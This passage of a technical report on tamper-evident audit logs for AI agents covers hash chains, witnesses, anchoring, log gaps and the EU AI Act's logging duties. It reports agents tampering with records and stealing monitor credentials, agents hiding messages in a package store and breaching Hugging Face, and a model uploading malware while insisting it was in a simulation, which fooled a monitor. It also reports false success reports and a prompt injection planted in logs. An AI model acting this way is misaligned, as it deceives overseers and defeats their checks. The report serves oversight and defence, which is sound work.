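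Crosby and Wallach described efficient versions of both proofs for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses them on a large scale. It lets website owners look for certificates they never requested.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines the two structures in a log for AI agents. A hash chain links the records, and every 100 records form a Merkle tree. The system hashes each tree's root together with the hash computed for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Proving that a record belongs to a batch of 100 takes seven hashes.

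The tree contains only hashes of the sensitive content, so an auditor can confirm that an approval existed without reading the customer's details. Each record's content has its own encryption key, so the shop can reveal the keys for three disputed refunds and keep the other records private. However, anyone who obtained a batch's main key could read the whole batch. Schneier and Kelsey's design similarly lets an auditor read selected records but not change them.

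### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator could keep two logs. The shop might show its payment company one in which a supervisor approved the £4,800 refund, and its insurer one in which the agent acted alone. Each log would have a valid chain and root, so the companies could detect the deception only by comparing roots with each other.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that signs the log's latest root and keeps a copy. Before signing the next root, it asks for a consistency proof from the last one, which it can check without reading the records. Once a witness has signed the payment company's version, it will refuse to sign the insurer's, because no valid proof connects the two.

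The payment company and the insurer have to insist on these signatures, and enough of the witnesses must be honest. Suppose the shop has four witnesses and auditors require signatures from three. To get both versions signed, the shop would need two groups of three witnesses, and any two such groups share at least two members. Both of those witnesses would have to sign conflicting roots, so corrupting one would not be enough. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough.

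Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of witnessing in which machines record the latest hashes of each other's logs. The shop's gateway and approval service could do this. An intruder who rewrote the gateway's log would then also have to change the approval service's log to hide the change. This adds little protection if the same administrator controls both machines.

### Timestamps, transparency logs and blockchains

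The shop can also anchor its log with an outside service. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. A transparency log is a public, append-only log that publishes Merkle proofs. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single computer can easily rewrite it.

| Anchor | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost | Typical delay | Does it expose two versions of a log? |
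|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | The service, including its key and clock | Low | Seconds | Not by itself, because the shop could timestamp both versions |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or its witnesses | Low | Seconds to a day | Yes, if someone looks for conflicting entries |
| Blockchain | The network as a whole, which must stay available and keep its history | About $0.002 to $7 per anchor | Seconds to an hour, depending on the chain | Yes, if the auditor knows which account is the shop's |

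Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the blockchain costs by measuring how much computation 100 anchors used on a test network and applying assumed prices. The higher figure is for Ethereum itself, and the lower one is for a network built on top of it.

They argue for blockchains mainly because the parties need not agree in advance on whom to trust. Suppose the shop's agent gives a task to another company's agent, and the two companies later disagree about whether the agent had permission. Each may reject the other's log or timestamping service, but both can check a public blockchain. The anchor also remains available if the shop goes out of business.

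The shop must still publish in advance which account and which program on the blockchain it uses, or it could anchor two versions under different names. The blockchain also stores only a short hash, so if the shop loses the records or refuses to hand them over, the anchor proves only that a log existed.

Many of the cheaper networks depend on one operator to put transactions in order. If that operator fails, anchors may arrive late or have to go through the more expensive main network. Brömme adds that the order of entries on a blockchain can reflect fees and network delays. That order therefore cannot show whether the supervisor approved the refund before the payment, so the shop's log needs its own sequence numbers.

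Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test blockchains against the alternatives. They say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that timestamping or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor. Brömme also proposes blockchain anchoring but accepts that other anchors could support the same design. For the shop, a transparency log with independent witnesses is probably enough. A blockchain makes more sense for disputes between companies that share no trusted third party.

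### How much recent history could disappear

An anchor protects only the records that came before it. If the shop anchors its log every ten minutes, an administrator can rewrite or delete up to ten minutes of records without contradicting an anchor. At one £499 refund a minute, that could hide £4,990 in payments. If the anchor takes another two minutes to become final, the exposed period could be 12 minutes.

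More frequent anchors reduce this loss but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off for 100,000 records arriving at one per second:

| Records per anchor | Exposed period | Total cost on Ethereum | Total cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Real agents do not produce records at a steady rate. If the shop's agent created only ten records an hour overnight, a batch of 100 would take ten hours to fill. The shop should therefore anchor after 100 records or one minute, whichever comes first.

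Brömme recommends anchoring important events, such as human approvals and changes to access rights, immediately, while routine messages wait for the next batch. For a £4,800 refund, the gateway could hold the payment until the approval is anchored. A customer would hardly notice a delay of a few seconds, but an hour's wait for a slow blockchain might be harder to justify.

An operator who wants to rewrite recent records could delay an anchor. Someone outside the operator's organization therefore has to know when anchors are due and investigate late ones. Agent Flight Recorder lets agents continue working while its blockchain is unavailable, so an outage also extends the time during which recent records can be rewritten.

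Forward-secure keys help during this period if the attacker is an intruder, who cannot forge records from before the break-in even if the shop has not anchored them yet. Schneier and Kelsey advise sending records to the trusted machine more often when break-ins are more likely. For example, a machine that might be compromised once a minute should send its log at least once or twice a minute.

### Speed, storage and detection

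Four recent systems show what tamper-evident logging costs:

| System | Speed | Storage | Detection of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' Nitro | 2 to 25 times less overhead than earlier systems | 24 bytes per record on average in a simulated mail server | All changes found in two attack scenarios, with 20 repetitions |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder | Median of 48 microseconds per record, against 20 for plain logging | 512 bytes per record, against 272 | All edits, deletions, reorderings and conflicting versions found at ten positions in a log |
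| Li's PRISM | 2.9 milliseconds on average to check 200 records, or 5.3 with anchors | Not reported | No rate reported |
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | At most 30 microseconds per decision, including database writes | Not reported | Passed software tests with edits and deletions, but no rate reported |

The results are not directly comparable because Nitro records events in the operating system, such as a program opening a file, while the other three record what an agent does. A single tool call can cause many operating-system events, so Nitro has to handle far more records.

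The storage and processing demands look small for the shop. With one Agent Flight Recorder record per call, a million calls a month would produce about 512 megabytes of records. At the speed Li measured, checking a million records would take about 15 seconds, or 27 with an anchor after every ten records. Agent Flight Recorder pauses for about 30 milliseconds after every 100th record to prepare an anchor, but it could do this work in the background.

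Kodathala reports thirty microseconds for a decision and two encrypted database writes, which seems very short. The measurement may not include saving the records permanently, in which case a power cut could erase the latest ones.

In Agent Flight Recorder's tests, a hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions. It missed only those that affected the last record, because no later record could reveal the change. Adding Merkle trees raised detection to 100%. The system detected no conflicting versions of the log until the researchers added anchors, after which it detected all of them.

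But the simulated attacker in the edit tests did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log would have defeated the hash chain and the Merkle trees, and only the anchors would have revealed the change. Kodathala acknowledges the same limit for aiAuthZ. Its gateway can supply the latest hash, but the operator has to store it somewhere outside the gateway's control.

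Zhao and colleagues also measured how many records systems lose when overloaded. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%, while an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost 31% to 98%. Nitro even did slightly better than eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection, which lost up to 4.9%.

The improvement came from redesigning the whole logger. When the researchers added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, keeping its overall design but removing the feature that saves important records first, the combination lost about 10% to 52% of records. Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so the cores can protect records in parallel. It also moves records out of the kernel's memory less often. A short wait in memory does not make a record easier to forge once Nitro has computed its code.

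A variant called Nitro-R saves time and space by discarding repeated events before protecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems. The shop should follow that advice, because five identical refund requests in a few seconds might be the main evidence of an attack.

Nitro's detection results come from tests in which it saved an encrypted running value after every record. It normally saves one only occasionally, so an auditor would know less precisely where the damage began. Zhao and colleagues also tested overload and tampering separately. If an overloaded system loses a record after computing its code, the auditor's check should fail just as if someone had deleted the record, but they did not measure how often that would cause a false alarm.

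## What can an unaltered log still fail to show?

A hash chain with an up-to-date anchor can show that nobody changed the shop's records, but not that the shop recorded every refund, because an unrecorded refund leaves no broken link in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not a goal of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A firm's agent keeps a log with valid signatures and an intact chain. The log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

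Zhao also proves that an auditor cannot confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email" from records that only the audited team writes. If the log shows three approved emails, the agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell which one happened. Disproving the claim takes only one email in an independent record, provided that a complete list of approvals contains none for that email.

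### Four places to record an action

The shop could record what its agent does at four points:

| Recording point | What it captures | What it can miss | Who could suppress a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent's stated reasons and results | Failed attempts, mistakes the agent did not notice and anything it leaves out | The agent, or anyone who can steer it |
| The framework (the program that runs the agent) | Prompts, the model's replies, and tool calls with their arguments | Actions by other programs that the agent starts | Anyone who controls the framework, which may include the agent |
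| The gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the verdict | Calls by other routes, and what a tool does after it receives a call | The gateway's administrator, or an intruder on its machine |
| The operating system or network | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The reason for an action, and events inside outside services | Whoever controls the kernel or the network equipment |

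A framework's log is more detailed than a gateway's but often easier for an attacker to reach, as Pirch and colleagues showed by tampering with agents' logs. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore treats the framework itself as a possible adversary and keeps a second log outside it that records every request to the model and every reply. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the framework's own log exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers inserted, while the outside log exposed all 28.

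An unaltered gateway log can still omit the most important action. When Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent frameworks but left their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An operator has to remove such tools or block their network access before treating the gateway's log as complete.

Recording in the operating system covers programs that never call the gateway. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the kernel, to observe an agent's encrypted traffic and its requests to the operating system. Without the traffic, an auditor might see that a program opened a customer file but not which complaint the agent was handling.

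OpenAI observed its models trying to tamper with their records, but found that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors used. This supports keeping records outside the agent's reach. But it is one company's account of its own systems, and OpenAI might not have observed an alteration that fully succeeded. On 19 July 2026, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a separate recorder needs protection too.

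An unaltered log can also contain too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. An auditor could confirm that the query took place but could not reconstruct it. For each refund, the shop needs to log at least the order, amount, account and result.

### Finding the gaps

If the gateway numbers every call, a log that jumps from 207 to 209 is missing a record. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating what agents have done, keeps a separate count for each of five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks. An action on an unmonitored channel gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering.

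Neither a hash chain nor record numbers alone can show that the latest records are missing. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logger for agents. To make such a loss detectable, an outside witness stores the number of records and the latest hash.

To find actions that never received a number, the shop can compare two independent records. The payment provider's statement is a good second record for refunds because neither the agent nor the gateway writes it:

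1. The shop exports the gateway's log and the provider's statement for the same day.
2. A program matches the entries by a shared reference number, then checks the amount and the account.
3. A payment without a gateway record suggests that someone bypassed the gateway or that the log lost an entry.
4. A gateway record without a payment suggests that the payment failed or is late, or that someone invented the record.

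In *Hearsay*, software makes the same two-way comparison. The paper's examiners did not notice false records in the framework's log, and giving them the outside log as well did not help.

An entry can be missing even when no violation occurred. In another of Zhao's examples, the list of approvals for one hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. An email from that hour has no matching approval, but one may have been on the lost list. Zhao would report the email as undecidable and treat the lost list as a separate failure.

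### Estimating what every log missed

Two incomplete logs can also help to estimate how many actions are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If each log misses actions independently of the other, then:

missing from both ≈ (only in log A × only in log B) / in both logs

Suppose 180 of the agent's changes to the shop's order database appear in both the activity log and a comparison of the database before and after the agent's shift. Another 120 appear only in the activity log, and 12 appear only in the comparison. The estimated number of changes missing from both is 120 × 12 / 180, or eight.

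In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on replayed agent sessions. Each run of the main test included a 15- to 45-second shutdown of the programs that forward log records. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions ended up in no log. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, such as late calls. If those count as failures, the result is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it.

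The accuracy of the range depended on the record of the final state. With only the two activity logs, the range was right in just 10 of the 277 runs, because a single outage tended to erase the same actions from both logs. A method based on gaps in request numbers was right in 34 runs.

Capture-recapture is much less useful against an attacker. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of correct ranges fell from about 95% to 19%, but the ranges hardly widened, so the result gave no sign of the error. Someone who removed only the records of fraudulent refunds would cause this kind of selective loss. The shop could use the method to measure accidental losses, but it should rely on the payment provider's statement to find fraud.

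### Copilot's missing audit entries

A gap of this kind affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using an organisation's files. The audit log normally shows which files Copilot read for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the expected log entry. Korman found the problem by chance while testing a product, but a dishonest employee could have exploited it.

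Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of Microsoft's response. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and said a full fix would be released on 17 August. It assigned no CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw, because customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same flaw a year earlier.

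OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, also says that Microsoft fixed the flaw without notifying customers. Heise's *AI assistant* explains that companies need complete audit logs to detect when documents reach the wrong people.

A fix can complete future logs but not restore missing entries. Customers who did not know about the gap had no reason to look for other evidence of who had read their files. A hash chain would not have helped them because there was no entry to protect. If Copilot read from the file store rather than from a copy, a separate record written by the store each time it released a document might have exposed the gap.

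### Between an action and its record

Even a correctly designed gateway can lose a record if it acts before it writes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example in which an agent gets permission to refund $450 and does so. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When it restarts, the chain is shorter but still valid.

Shaw reproduced this with a policy engine whose database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed its check.

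The alternative is to save the record before returning a decision, and to return none if saving fails. Shaw tested this in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain.

But the chain also contained decisions that clients never received or received too late. Clients got no answer to 287 requests, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. An "allow" in the log therefore doesn't prove that the refund went out. The shop's gateway should write one record before it releases a call and another when the payment tool replies. If the second record is missing, staff can check the payment provider's statement.

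Saving first takes time, accounting for about 45% of the server's work on each decision at low load. One customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second, which is ample for the shop's million calls a month, or about 0.4 a second on average. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop and did not test power cuts. The guarantee also depends on the settings, because by default the software lets an action go ahead without a decision and only records that the decision was missing.

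### Accurate records of false statements

If an agent writes "refund completed" when the payment failed, an unaltered log will still contain that false statement. Coding agents often make this kind of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims it identified overstated what the agent had achieved.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared agents' reports with the actual state of the systems they were changing. In 23 of 56 trials under normal conditions, the agents did not meet the requirements, but they reported success in 21 of them. They had checked the system at least once before 20 of these 21 false reports, so telling an agent to check its work may not be enough.

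An agent's false report can be an honest mistake. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process undid the agent's repair about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a check had briefly succeeded. Tests of the final result caught all 11 errors.

Agents' reports also leave things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) had the same observer answer questions about 37 coding tasks, using either the full execution records or only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The observer scored 40.7 points lower without the full records. A supervisor who reads only summaries may not learn that the agent tried three other tools before the refund went through.

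The shop should store the agent's statements separately from facts that other components have confirmed. "The agent reported a refund" and "the payment provider confirmed a refund" need different fields, because only the second is evidence that the customer got the money.

An unaltered log can also identify the wrong actor, or identify the actor too broadly. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same credential for the package store. A log that listed only the credential could not have shown which agent had written a message in the store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research programs on 5 and 6 July. Similarly, Zhao notes that a valid approval under a person's account does not show what that person understood.

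### When an AI reads the log

Companies increasingly use AI models to review logs because there is too much text for people to read. But a log can contain the agent's own arguments, which can mislead the reviewer.

Anthropic tested this with its 2026 incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. Its new monitors, which review a model's reasoning and actions afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. This reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on, and Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

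Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The shop could therefore have one reviewer judge actions and results without seeing the agent's explanations, and have a second reviewer read everything.

A log can also contain instructions from an attacker, for example in a customer's message. In an otherwise harmless log, Kodathala hid one instruction to leak data, then tested five models on versions of four lengths. The models tried to follow the instruction in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and length. One model refused at the shortest length but complied at all three longer ones. An AI that reviews the shop's logs should therefore have only a tool for flagging records to a person. A planted instruction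 could then still distort its verdict but could not make it issue a refund.

### Warnings that came too early or too late

A complete and truthful log protects nobody until someone reads it and acts. OpenAI had signs of trouble about eight weeks before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the package store as a message board, and notices forbidden internet access. |
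| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues. |
| 5 July | Another alert leads responders to the compromised package store. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion. |

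Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the early signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. More logging would not have fixed the gap in knowledge between OpenAI's teams. According to the company, one team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance in early July.

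Anthropic, by contrast, did not know which records to search. In August, while collecting transcripts for the research group METR, it noticed a set that its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The set included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 80 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. But an AI reviewer can be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was, so the search does not completely rule out other incidents.

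The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company's duty to report an incident starts only when the company knows about it. Few other developers could afford to search that many transcripts.

The shop has far fewer records, so it can compare the gateway's log with the payment statement every day and make a named person responsible for each mismatch. It can also test the process by adding a harmless unmatched entry to a copy of the statement and measuring how long staff take to respond. OpenAI is adding automated tests of its own detection systems for a similar reason.

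### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. But the longer the shop keeps its logs, the longer it holds customers' names, addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal or an employee misuse. A customer may also ask the shop to delete their data, and simply deleting a record would break the hash chain.

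Encryption offers a way out. The shop can erase the content of a record but keep the evidence that the record existed:

1. The gateway encrypts each customer's personal details with a separate random key.
2. It hashes the encrypted details and includes that hash in the chained record, along with the time, the tool and the verdict.
3. To erase the details, the shop destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted text remains but nobody can read it.
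4. The gateway adds a new record stating when the erasure took place and who approved it.

The encrypted text has not changed, so its hash still matches and the chain still verifies. Kodathala's aiAuthZ instead deletes the encrypted content but keeps the row. The row's place in the chain depends on a hash of the content, not on the encrypted text. aiAuthZ also records each erasure in the chain.

A hash of the original content can reveal that content if it is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a record concerns a particular email address could hash the address and compare the result with the logged hash. Hashing the encrypted text instead avoids this, as does adding a random secret to the content before hashing and destroying the secret later.

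Erasure also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup. In systems such as Agent Flight Recorder, where a main key can unlock many records, destroying one record's key is presumably not enough while the main key exists.

The shop can reduce the problem by recording less. The logger Zorz describes never stores a tool call's raw arguments, only hashes and a redacted summary. But it finds personal data by looking for common patterns, so it could miss a customer's description of an illness. Zhao recommends that an independent second record contain only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on access and retention. For refunds, a reference number, an amount, a time and a coded account number may be enough.

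An insider could use erasure to destroy evidence of fraud, so the shop should suspend erasure for any record under investigation and require a second person to approve each erasure request. It also has to choose how long to keep the content. If it destroyed keys after six months, it could still prove in August that someone had approved a £4,800 refund in early January, but it could no longer read the complaint that led to the refund.

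## What do laws and standards require, and does practice comply?

From December 2027, EU law will require organisations that use certain AI systems to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. Most other rules for control paths come from guidance and voluntary standards, which a company can ignore unless a contract or another law makes them binding.

### Duties for high-risk systems in the EU

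The EU AI Act's main logging and security duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the one for medical devices, and some of the AI in products covered by those laws also counts as high-risk. The refund agent would probably fall outside both lists, but an agent the shop bought to screen job applicants would normally be high-risk. The company that sold it would be the "provider" and the shop would be the "deployer".

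| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What its wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether anyone can alter the records |
| 15 | Provider | Resilience against errors and outside attacks | Attacks by authorised insiders |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping logs for at least six months | Who may edit the logs during that time |
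| 26 | Deployer | Keeping logs for at least six months, monitoring the system and suspending its use if it may present a risk | How quickly the system has to stop |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs: helping people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out whether the three purposes require logging every tool call.

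The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...". This covers an outsider who exploits a flaw to get a forged approval accepted. It is less clear that it covers an administrator, who has authorisation, or an agent that evades its controls without any outside influence. It is also unclear whether it covers someone who edits last month's log, since that doesn't change how the system works today. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require a control to fail closed.

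The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to believe the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar way for people to interrupt the system. Neither article limits how long the system's last action may continue after a stop.

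Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change either period.

### New dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, six days before they were due to apply to the uses in Annex III. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The main reasons the regulation gives for the delay are that the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems were late.

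If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A recruitment agent that started work in November 2027 could therefore run without them for years. Agents change often, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model or a new set of tools as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

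The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15, 19 or 26, but they added a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, can satisfy those requirements by meeting certain conditions in that act. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect stored data, commands and settings against unauthorised changes, so it comes closer to protecting a control path than Article 15 does.

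### Records, but not tamper-evidence

None of the four articles requires an operator to make changes to a log detectable. Suppose the recruitment agent writes its log to a plain text file on a server where ten administrators can edit it. If the file covers the required events and the shop keeps it for six months, the shop appears to meet the wording of Articles 12 and 26, even though any of the administrators could rewrite the reason for a rejection.

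A regulator could argue for a stricter reading. Article 12 is meant to make a system's operation traceable, and an edited log is not a reliable record of that operation. A deployer whose staff delete records has also failed to keep them. Even on this reading, the breach would be losing or changing the records. The deployer would have no explicit duty to use a hash chain or an outside anchor, and without one the regulator might never discover the breach.

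Article 26 also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. If the shop built its own gateway around the recruitment agent, the gateway's log might not be covered, although it would probably be more trustworthy than the agent's own log.

Six months can also be too short, as it would have been for the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August 2026.

The amendments let the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, order an operator to retain data. Its inspectors can also seal records during a visit, and the Office can fine an operator for supplying misleading information. These powers help preserve evidence once an investigation has begun, but they don't reveal whether records were edited before then.

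### Technical standards still in draft

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do are presumed to have met the matching legal duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

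| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft; formal comment stage began on 28 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems, worldwide | Final draft in June 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft; formal comment stage began on 7 May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published in 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems | Published |

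The logging draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *prEN 18229-1*, is due to be published on 30 May 2027. Companies would then have about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, or less if the Commission's review takes time. CEN's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, had reached the same stage three weeks earlier. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists both drafts as under development and the quality-management standard as published.

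The logging draft defines traceability more precisely than the Act. Under the draft, logs should let an authority or a provider reconstruct how the system worked and verify that it matched the version placed on the market. For the recruitment agent, this suggests that the log should identify the model and policy versions in use, much as the shop's signed approvals include a policy version.

If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A rejected applicant may not learn for a year that an agent treated them unfairly, so keeping logs for six months might not be enough.

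This draft could still require tamper-evidence, since it has a clause on "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". It also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so a log that has been edited or shortened would lack integrity. But the entire part on implementing logs, including storage and retention, fits on one page, so it is unlikely to contain detailed cryptographic rules.

More detail could come from the international standard, which the European draft incorporates by reference. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes a common model for recording events that also addresses security and privacy. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

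ETSI, another European standards body, has already published its baseline, which companies can use now. It is separate from the cybersecurity draft that CEN is preparing for the AI Act. The Five Eyes agencies list the ETSI baseline as further reading, alongside a British code of practice.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners goes into much more detail about control paths than the Act, but creates no legal duties. It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with keys or certificates that no other agent shares. Applied to the shop, the main recommendations on identity work like this:

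1. The shop gives each of its 50 refund agents a separate key and enters the keys in a trusted registry, together with each agent's role.
2. Agents use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or to a service.
3. The receiver looks up the caller's key and refuses any key that is not in the registry.
4. Before a privileged call, such as a refund, the agent supplies a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity.
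5. From time to time, the shop compares the registry with the agents that are actually running.

The last step can expose two kinds of mistake. If the registry lists 50 agents but 51 are running, someone may have started one without permission. If only 48 are running, two registered keys may be unused and exposed to theft. The registry does not stop a thief who has copied a working agent's key, because that key is on the list.

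The agencies also recommend signing commands, checking the integrity of task definitions, and using attestation to show that an agent is running unmodified code. They want people to be able to monitor an agent live and interrupt it during a task. High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

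The guidance relies mainly on access rights to protect logs. It recommends that agents run in isolated areas from which they cannot write to the logs, that a person review any request to delete a record before it is carried out, and that several independent monitoring systems compare the agents' reports with the system's logs. These measures would have stopped the patching agent in the guidance's scenario from clearing the firewall logs. The recommendations do not include hash chains or outside anchors, so an administrator with direct access to the storage could still change a record unnoticed.

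The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Preparing £4,800 refunds arguably falls outside that limit, even with a supervisor's approval.

### Does mutual TLS ensure non-repudiation?

According to the guidance, organisations should use mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means a sender cannot credibly deny having sent a message, because the evidence would convince an outsider. Mutual TLS does not provide this for individual messages.

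Suppose the payment provider says that agent 12 requested a £4,800 refund, and the shop says the agent requested £48. They had a mutual TLS connection at the time, and the provider kept a complete recording of it. An independent auditor examines the recording:

1. The handshake contains agent 12's signature. It shows that someone with the agent's private key took part in this connection.
2. The signature covers only the handshake messages. The agent made it before sending the refund request, so it does not cover the amount.
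3. The refund request has an authentication code, but the code depends on a secret that both ends share. The provider could have written "£4,800" itself and computed a valid code for it.

The recording therefore proves that the two programs connected, but not what either sent. During the connection, the provider could be confident that the request came from agent 12, because it knew it had not written the request itself. The auditor does not know whether the provider wrote it.

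If a load balancer ended the agent's connection, the recording would not even contain agent 12's signature.

The agencies' separate recommendation to sign commands would fill part of the gap. If agent 12 signed the order number, amount, account and time, the provider could show the auditor a signature that the provider could not have made itself. The shop would need to sign ordinary tool calls as well as commands. The provider would also have to sign its replies, because otherwise it could later deny having confirmed the payment.

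Even a signature ties a message only to a key. The shop could claim that a thief had used the key, and the auditor would then need evidence of how the shop stored it. The agent's signature also does not show that a supervisor approved the refund. Mutual TLS is still worth using to prevent impersonation on a connection, but it does not provide the evidence an organisation needs to settle disputes.

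### NIST's open questions

A February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues leaves open how to ensure non-repudiation for agents and how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner".

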